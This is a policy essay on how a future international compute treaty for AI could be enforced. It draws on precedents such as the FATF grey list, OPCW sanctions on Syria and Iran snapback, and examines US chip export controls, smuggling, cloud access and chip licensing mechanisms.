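The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its main penalty is to publish a *grey list* of countries with serious gaps in their controls. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries and estimated that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. In a 2016 study of bank payments, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that listed countries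 received 7 to 10% fewer payments from abroad. The two studies measure different things and neither settles the size of the effect, but both effects are large for a penalty that consists only of publishing a list.

The FATF grey list works because banks respond to it on their own, so no government has to vote for sanctions. A country can avoid being listed only if several members object. In February 2018 China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey at first opposed listing Pakistan, according to press reports. China and Saudi Arabia gave way, and Turkey couldn't stop the listing alone. Pakistan stayed on the list from June 2018 to October 2022, when it had completed 34 required reforms. Turkey, itself a FATF member, was on the list from 2021 to 2024. But the United States has never been on the list, although in 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies.

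A compute treaty could publish a list of states that have refused inspections or can't account for their chips. Lenders and insurers might then charge more for data centres there. This would matter to a country trying to attract its first large data centre, but would have little effect on a country whose government pays for its own.

### Syria's lost vote

In April 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons, but Syria did not do so. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast,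 not counting abstentions, so 68 votes would have been enough.

Syria couldn't block the decision to take away its vote, but the penalty came four years after the attacks and did it almost no harm. Bashar al-Assad's government never gave a full account of its chemical weapons, and it still had no vote when rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

The Security Council had already tried and failed to impose sanctions, the more severe step. In 2013 it had promised to impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. When it voted on sanctions in February 2017, nine members were in favour, but Russia and China vetoed them.

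Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The record of the OPCW, which Üzümcü headed until 2018, partly supports their argument. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members declared, but this depended on the members' willingness to give up the weapons. Syria tested what happens when a member is unwilling.

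### Canada and North Korea leave

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for industrial countries for 2008 to 2012. If a country exceeded its limit, the excess plus 30% was deducted from its limit for the next period. For example, exceeding the limit by 100 million tonnes meant a deduction of 130 million tonnes. The country also lost the right to sell emission permits.

Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice of withdrawal, and its membership ended 16 days before the commitment period did. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that staying in would have cost 14 billion Canadian dollars, mainly for buying permits from other countries. The 1.3-for-1 penalty never applied. It would have been weak even if Canada had stayed, because a country had to agree to its own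 limit for the next period and could hold out for a loose one. Japan and Russia remained members but accepted no limit for that period.

The same committee had more success with a smaller penalty. In April 2008 it barred Greece from emissions trading because its system for measuring emissions was inadequate. Greece wanted immediate access to trading and the system was cheap to fix, so it made the changes and got its trading rights back within seven months.

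North Korea had much more to gain by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it one day before the three months' notice ran out. In January 2003 it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, since only one day of notice remained. The following month the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council by 31 votes to none, with two abstentions. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. Much harsher sanctions followed in 2017, and the country's recorded exports fell by about 86% in 2018, but it kept its weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, so in their view North Korea is violating a treaty that it says it has left.

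Compute treaties can try to make leaving either difficult or useless. The draft by Scher and colleagues does both on paper. A state must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters, and after leaving it remains a legitimate target for the treaty's harshest measures. Scher and colleagues concede, citing North Korea, that these barriers may not hold. They mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as American and Chinese kill switches in each other's clusters. The switches would prevent a state from leaving with working chips, though any defence ministry would strongly oppose them.

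Finke examined the exit clauses of eight sets of agreements and found that most let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. He recommends a notice period of four months, shorter than in about 72% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study. He worries that an outsider could buy enough chips to catch up while the members are still bound, and four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

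A four-month notice period for withdrawal suits a member that fears an outsider, while a twelve-month period gives the remaining members time to prepare for the departure. A compromise would be to allow four months' notice only when the technical body confirms that an outsider is building a cluster above a stated size, and to require twelve months otherwise.

### How UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025

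In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. The negotiators knew that Russia or China might later veto new sanctions, so they agreed that if a participant complained of a serious violation, the old ones would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and none could use its veto to stop them from returning.

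France, Germany and Britain filed a complaint on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, while the agreement allowed 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67%. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

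The procedure, known as *snapback*, worked as its drafters intended, but only because they had settled in advance who could trigger it and when that right would expire. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and 13 of the other 14 Council members refused to accept its complaint. The three European governments later triggered it seven weeks before the right to complain expired.

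Snapback can't force states to apply the sanctions, though. Russia and China called them void, and China was buying roughly 90% of Iran's exported oil. The procedure made a formal decision almost certain, but the penalty was weaker because Iran's main oil customer ignored it. Iran did not give up enrichment, and in November it ended an inspection arrangement it had made with the IAEA two months earlier.

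### The missing middle steps in the draft by Scher and colleagues

The draft by Scher and colleagues is much faster than any of these procedures. A state that a member suspects must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council then approves a challenge inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can:

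- require more monitoring or restrict the state's AI activities,
- make the state give up AI hardware,
- call for sanctions,
- recommend *Protective Actions*, which include sabotage by hacking and military strikes on data centres.

The treaty's weakness is its voting rule. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and takes all decisions on inspections and violations by consensus. Nothing in the draft excludes the accused country from the vote, so either member can block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself, and can do the same for an ally. The country being inspected must also approve the members of the inspection team, although the treaty's technical body keeps lists of acceptable inspectors to prevent endless objections.

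An earlier version of the plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoided this. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the Security Council, and approves inspections by majority. If all members attended, eight could vote to send inspectors to Nevada or Xinjiang over the host's objection. This procedure is closer to those that produced decisions against Russia and Syria, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept it.

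Scher and colleagues leave the United States and China some ways to act alone. Every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector. If China suspects the United States of cheating, its inspectors can stop approving American runs without a vote. A member with "credible evidence" may also take Protective Actions without a vote in advance. The Council reviews these actions afterwards by consensus, so the United States could block a finding that its own air strike was unjustified.

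Between the two countries that matter most, the treaty therefore offers polite questions, delays to medium-sized training runs, and force. The only moderate penalties are the sanctions that either could impose without a treaty. A reversed vote would supply some of the missing steps:

> If the technical body reports that a party has exceeded the training cap or refused an inspection, all approvals for training in that party's territory are suspended at once. After 14 days the party also loses its vote and its access to shared compute. Two thirds of the parties, excluding the accused, may vote to stop either measure.

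The immediate suspension matters because 100,000 H100s can perform almost 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 14 days, about 50 times the draft's cap. The clause would also need a technical body that the accused state can't block. Under the current draft, either power can veto that body's decisions and refuse to appoint its head. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also used a reversed vote for its trade rulings, but in December 2019 the United States stopped the WTO's appeals body from working by refusing to allow the appointment of new judges.

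### Responding before there is proof

All of this assumes that somebody can establish the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly severe responses to evidence that is only suggestive:

1. Ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or company more intensively, for example by re-running more of its logged work.
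3. Use methods that are normally too intrusive, and as a last resort let inspectors read the code.
4. Demand that some or all of the state's AI clusters be switched off during the investigation.
5. Apply part of the penalty, or threaten to apply the full penalty with some probability.

The second response also gives operators a reason to keep good records, because an investigation burdens the state as well as the inspectors. The fourth has serious consequences if the suspicion is wrong, and Baker and colleagues reserve it for extreme cases.

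The fifth is meant to stop a state from splitting one large violation into many doubtful ones. Suppose five separate incidents each have a 25% chance of being real violations. No single one would justify punishment, but the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. If the full penalty is 40, members could impose a quarter of it, or 10, for each incident. An innocent state would suffer the same loss as a guilty one, which is hard to defend. Members should therefore limit partial penalties to things they can give back, such as approvals for new training runs.

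Baker and colleagues don't say who should choose among the five responses, and the older treaties succeeded or failed depending on how they settled that question. The technical body could decide on the first two responses, but the last three need a political decision. If they require the accused state's consent, they are useless against a state that is actually cheating.

### What the other members may lawfully do

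Governments don't need permission for *retorsion*, meaning unfriendly but legal acts. Unless another treaty forbids it, a government can refuse visas, cut aid or stop selling chips to another state.

A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally be illegal, such as freezing a foreign government's assets or suspending a trade agreement, and that becomes lawful as an answer to another state's illegal act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual conditions in 2001:

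- The other state must actually have broken an obligation.
- The injured state must first call on it to stop and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The response must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and must end when the violation ends.
- It may not involve force.

The Commission left open whether states that aren't directly injured may also take countermeasures. A compute treaty could settle this among its members by declaring that every violation of the cap injures all of them.

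Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the other parties can also jointly suspend a treaty towards a state that has seriously breached it, and that state has no vote. A single party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as a secret training run far above the cap would. After such a violation by the United States, China could lawfully resume training, although it would have to defend its judgment of the facts.

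The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a treaty between some states can't override the Charter. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require striking first. Most lawyers who accept a right to strike first limit it to an attack that is about to happen. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes Under International Law*, a law firm's guide, explains that war to remove a threat that may develop later has no valid legal basis under the Charter. A data centre in the middle of a training run is at best a borderline case of an imminent attack. Grimal and Pollard (2023) defend some pre-emptive strikes against grave threats that aren't yet imminent, arguing that AI could help decide when such strikes are necessary, but they call their own position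 "highly provocative".

### Great-power immunity

The historical record supports critics of compute treaties who say that powerful states escape punishment. The bodies described above imposed penalties on Syria, Greece, Pakistan, and Russia when it was short of money. Each violator either lacked a veto or needed something from the other states. Finke assumes that material penalties would do little to constrain the great powers in an AI agreement, and that these states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

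*The Closing Window* (2026) considers a related objection, that leaders may be unwilling to commit to harsh enforcement such as military action. It replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to follow through. This is plausible for governments that joined out of fear, but it doesn't apply to those that joined for cheap chips or to please an ally, and they could easily be the majority.

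Two great powers don't need a treaty body to punish each other, because each can resume training. The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that outside auditors could check this restraint. If they are right, ending the agreement would penalise both sides, and nobody could veto that penalty.

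The threat that the leading country will restart AI development weakens as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the leader has a six-month lead. At the start, a follower that secretly broke the pause would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader would have time to notice and restart. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and after two years the follower would need only 5.74 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the leader has less time to respond.

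| Version of Gan's example | Cooperation can last until month |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Starting assumptions, but monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Starting assumptions, but monitoring at twice the cost | 0 |

Gan's values for how much each country values its position are assumptions, so the months are only illustrative. Still, the paper tests Plan A, a proposal to pause frontier development for five years, and even the longest period in the table above is little more than half of that.

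The obvious remedy is to slow the growth in chips as well as training. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the Executive Council to limit yearly chip production, partly so that a state that leaves the treaty can't race ahead immediately. Unlike a penalty, such a limit reduces the gain from cheating in the deterrence condition.

### Escalation and states outside the treaty

The harshest penalties can start the conflict that the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for Protective Actions. In both bombing campaigns, the attackers lost much of their ability to monitor what they were trying to stop. UN inspectors left Iraq before the 1998 bombing, and Iraq didn't let them return for almost four years. After the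 2025 strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer check where the enriched uranium was. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous, because China and the United States have nuclear weapons and Iraq and Iran did not.

Scher and colleagues reply that states would take such action in an emergency whatever the treaty said, and that spelling out the threat makes it more credible and easier to limit. Their draft makes force a last resort and requires a public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping. It forbids the attacker from annexing territory or using the threat as a pretext for regime change, and asks the other members not to treat a measured action as a provocation. The clauses on purpose and stopping conditions are worth having. The provocation clause is the least convincing part of the draft, since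 it would bind the country under attack when that country had most reason to ignore it.

These safeguards also assume that an attacker wants to justify itself. *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the United States used to offer legal reasons, however strained, for using force, but has now given up the pretence. It cites the January 2026 raid on Caracas in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Other lawyers see this period as a reason to write new rules. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal work in response to technology companies' own warnings. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, when the government still made some effort to justify its uses of force legally.

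Protective Actions against non-members are the hardest to defend. A state that never joined has broken no promise, so members can't use countermeasures against it for violating the cap. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that the UN imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN members. They are a precedent for taking a non-member to the Council, where a permanent member can protect it with a veto. Without a Council decision, members are left with retorsion, which is lawful but unfriendly conduct such as refusing to deal with the outsider. In practice, that mainly means controlling what they sell.

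## Withholding chips, equipment and cloud access

AI chips are harder to replace than most goods. Several steps of their production each depend on one to three companies, and no country makes frontier chips entirely with its own machines and materials. Supplier countries can therefore penalize a state that breaks a compute rule by cutting off its supply. Most other treaties lack this penalty because a state that loses one supplier can usually find another or make the goods itself. The Montreal Protocol, for example, cut non-members off from CFCs, but any country with an ordinary chemical industry could produce them.

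Withholding chips works slowly because a state keeps the chips it already has. If an excluded state owns 500,000 H100-equivalents and everyone else doubles their stock each year, after three years its stock will be an eighth as large relative to theirs as it was at the start, but it can still perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days. Withholding chips therefore deters a government that cares about its future in AI, but it doesn't stop a training run that has already begun. Suppliers can end cloud access within hours, though this hurts only states whose companies rent compute.

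### Whose consent a coalition needs

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can stop the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands, and indirectly the United States and Germany, where key parts are made |
| Other chip-making machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States and Japan |
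| Advanced logic chips and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and United States |

A chip has to pass through every production step, so one government can sometimes stop production alone. If the Netherlands refuses to license exports of ASML's best machines, no other company can supply a replacement. Where two countries host suppliers, both have to agree. If South Korea kept selling memory, an American ban on Micron's sales would mainly raise the price. A coalition trying to block every step therefore needs the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty that includes China, so it would have to apply the rules through its own law.

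Withholding supplies also takes effect faster at some steps in the supply chain than at others. A chip designer that can't get memory or packaging runs out of finished products within months. A factory that can't buy new lithography machines keeps using its old ones for years, as long as someone services them.

Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two include export controls on chip-making equipment, and only one would restrict non-members' access to cloud computing.

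### How an American chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, runs the controls. An exporter has to answer four questions:

1. *Is the item on the control list?* Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Processing score and performance density decide whether a chip belongs there.
2. *Who will get it, and where?* The answer depends on the destination, the buyer, and the country where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
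3. *What will the buyer do with it?* Some uses require a licence even if the sale would otherwise be free.
4. *Will BIS grant the licence?* For some sales it decides case by case. For others it applies a *presumption of denial*, which in practice usually means no.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so American export controls would have little effect if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. The *foreign direct product rule* extends them to a foreign-made item if it was made using certain American technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory is itself a product of such technology. The item must also meet a technical description. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can reach nearly all advanced AI chips.

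If a Swiss firm designs an AI chip and a Taiwanese company makes it, the Swiss firm needs an American licence to sell it to a laboratory in Shanghai, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has good reason to comply, since it depends on American machines, spare parts and customers. It stopped taking orders from Huawei in 2020, after Washington wrote a version of this licensing rule specifically for Huawei.

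BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 extended the version for advanced chips to destinations worldwide. The US government has since abandoned most of the rule but kept the worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The Netherlands has withheld licences for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines bound for China since 2019, after American lobbying. In October 2022 the United States restricted American companies' sales of less advanced chipmaking equipment to China and barred American citizens from supporting advanced Chinese factories. American manufacturers complained that the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could take their customers. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached a deal in January 2023, but none of them published it.

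Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and Dutch rules on ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines followed in September. Neither government named China as the target. The last allied rule came 11 months after the first American one, and buyers used that time to stockpile.

The allies also adopted narrower controls than the United States. The Dutch rules left out two older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, although a factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. In October 2023, the United States claimed authority over shipments of these machines to advanced Chinese factories because they contained some American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing a year later. The United States also barred its citizens from servicing machines already in China, but neither ally did the same.

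In December 2024 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making equipment. It exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries but covered machines made in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. Allies with adequate controls of their own could thus avoid US regulation of their companies. They were concerned about Chinese military use, but they also knew that the United States could impose its rules without their consent.

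### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips almost everywhere. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, with compliance generally due from 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). It also controlled the weights of the most advanced models, unless the developer had published them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes three tiers of countries:

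| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close allies and chip producers, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No cap on chips within the tier |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027 |
| 3 | States under American arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

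Buyers in second-tier countries could order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without counting towards the national cap. Companies there that met strict security conditions could get up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. American cloud companies with a worldwide authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three quarters in first-tier countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

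According to CSIS, the aim was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind a frontier of 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap alone could not do that, because a country that pooled the 49,901 H100-equivalents it was allowed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days. The cap still annoyed many governments. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier. Poland and the Baltic states, among Washington's keenest supporters, were left out, as was Malaysia, which was about to become the world's third-largest data centre country. CSIS warned that middle-tier states might build their own alternatives or turn to open Chinese models rather than accept permanent dependence.

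In May 2025, shortly before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. Formal repeal took another 18 months. The rule was the closest thing yet to a worldwide system of compute quotas, and it offered better terms to buyers who accepted supervision. But the United States set the quotas without giving the countries subject to them a vote, and it had no quota itself.

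### The American rules in force in December 2026

One of the two newer rules that matter most is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). It lets officials consider sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed but more memory. It limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The seller must also show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity from American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

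Limiting H200 exports to China to half of US sales is generous. If Nvidia sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could seek licences to export 500,000 to China, enough to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. That is the highest threshold at which any of the draft treaties would ban training.

The second rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. They also need one to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the official reason, a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries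 will end up elsewhere.

Lawmakers want to go further through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released a text that would tighten limits on China's access to AI chips. The House could vote that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

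One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Match Act covers chip-making equipment and is meant to align allied controls with American ones. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling.

### Smuggled chips

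Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had reached China in the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China (reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, 2026). Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to count while the real ones went to China. At about $31,000 per H100, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days.

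The sums in the Megaspeed case are larger but less certain. Johnson reports that Megaspeed, which American officials suspect of ties to the Chinese state, made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The news site The Information puts related chip sales to China at over $7 billion. Part of the difference may be chips that stayed in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers could lawfully rent them.

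Requiring licences for five likely transit countries lets officials ask questions before a sale, but a false buyer can lie on the application. Checks after delivery aren't much use unless they are unannounced, and inspectors should switch some servers on.

### Rented capacity abroad

For years Chinese companies could legally rent chips that American export controls barred them from buying. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American controls therefore didn't stop foreign data centres from renting chips to customers who couldn't have imported them. CSIS, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of capacity by 2027 in Malaysia alone. If ByteDance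 filled all of it with AI chips, it would have the equivalent of roughly 600,000 H100s.

The November 2026 rule is the main cure so far. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. The licence duty begins when a data centre provides more than 12 million points of total processing score, which works out to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s.

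At 40% of maximum speed, the chips deliver about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes 38 days and 10²⁵ takes just over a year. The threshold is low enough to cover frontier training but would still allow a run that the strictest treaty draft bans.

The rule adds up data centres that are linked and share work. It also covers chips that an operator already owns and later turns over to Chinese customers. Operators who already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of the operators needing a licence. If the company then combined the chips for a single run, the sites might count as linked, but each operator might not know about the other nine. Regulators could require operators to ask large customers what else they rent, and could penalise false answers.

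The rule also works by controlling the movement of chips outside the United States, so it may not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the government control remote access directly. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what users of a social network see next, so officials will have to tell that work apart from training on the same chips.

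### Purchases by subsidiaries

BIS keeps an *Entity List* of foreign companies that can't buy controlled American goods, and often any American goods, without a licence. Previously, a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The *affiliates rule* of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. If the second company sells a 6% stake to an unlisted buyer, the rule no longer covers the firm, and such a sale can be arranged quickly.

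The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it further, until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. The chip controls are less exposed to this gap because they depend on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of who is on the list.

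Buyers can also order chips through a company they don't own. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC chip inside a Huawei processor. TSMC had made it for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, and officials later told CSIS that Huawei had obtained more than two million such chips this way. An ownership test would not have stopped the orders. BIS now requires factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer is approved or there is good evidence otherwise, and the November rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption. Placing the burden of proof on the factory seems better than relying on an ownership test, since TSMC can see what it is making.

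### Location checks and renewable licences

Chips could themselves help enforce the rules. A location check, which times signals between a chip and servers at known locations, would show whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still in or near Malaysia. It wouldn't show what the chip is computing or for whom.

The Chip Security Act would make a check like this compulsory for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill allows inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chip. Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Under the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department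 would choose the method and have up to a year to require it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so owners could prepare for them. Company statements would be even weaker, because smugglers who lied to buy the chips would also lie in the statements.

*Offline licensing* goes further by making chips stop working unless somebody renews their permission:

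1. The manufacturer builds a protected counter and a verification key into the chip.
2. A licensing authority issues a small file that permits a set number of operations or days, and signs it with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works. It needs no internet connection, since a technician can deliver the file on a memory stick.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new file.

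If chips needed a renewable licence to run, suppliers could disable them even after selling them. This would address the problem of the 500,000 chips that an excluded state already has. But a state that breaks with the authority could keep computing until its licences expire. With 100,000 H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP under a 30-day licence, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ under a one-week licence. To protect a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, licences for a site of that size would have to last less than three days.

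Whoever holds the secret key can switch off other countries' AI. If Nvidia holds it, the American government can order Nvidia to refuse renewals. If Washington and Beijing each hold half, either can shut down both countries' chips. A treaty could divide the key among several holders, in which case the arithmetic is that of a vote:

refusals needed to stop a renewal = holders − signatures required + 1.

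If three of five holders must sign, blocking approval takes three refusals; if four must sign, it takes two. Requiring fewer signatures makes the system harder to abuse, but also makes a violator with allies among the holders harder to punish.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine offline licensing with built-in FLOP limits and restrictions on which chips can work together. They concede that not all of these mechanisms are ready to deploy, and none exists at the scale a treaty would need. Manufacturers would have to add counters that an owner can't reset and protect the chip against people who have physical access to it for months. Anyone who stole the key used to sign licenses could license every chip in the system. Most of the millions of chips already in use would stay outside the system until their owners replaced them.

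Buyers may also refuse such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions and argued that kill switches would help hackers. A government that fears a US-controlled switch might accept one that several states control, but nobody has offered that so far.

### Substitution and retaliation

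Threatening to withhold chips and equipment gives a state a reason to develop its own. China has invested heavily in its own chips, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. For now, China remains far behind in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work.

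This is good evidence that China's shortage of chips is real, though not that the controls caused all of it. It is less reassuring if the goal is to enforce a training cap than if the goal is to win a race. If Colossus 2 had a million H100-equivalents, 7% of them would be 70,000, enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks.

Targets also retaliate, usually with materials that the other side needs:

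| Control | What China did next |
|---|---|
| Dutch rule on lithography machines, 30 June 2023 | Announced licences for gallium and germanium exports, 3 July 2023 |
| American controls on memory and equipment, 2 December 2024 | Banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, 3 December 2024 |
| American affiliates rule, 30 September 2025 | Announced licences for some foreign goods with as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, 9 October 2025 |

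China's 2025 rule copied the American method by claiming authority over goods made abroad with Chinese inputs. China and the United States both suspended their 2025 rules that November. This exchange of restrictions suggests that a supplier coalition needs to stockpile the materials its target controls before it acts, and needs a way to help the member that suffers most. In autumn 2025, after the Dutch government took powers over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers soon ran short of basic chips.

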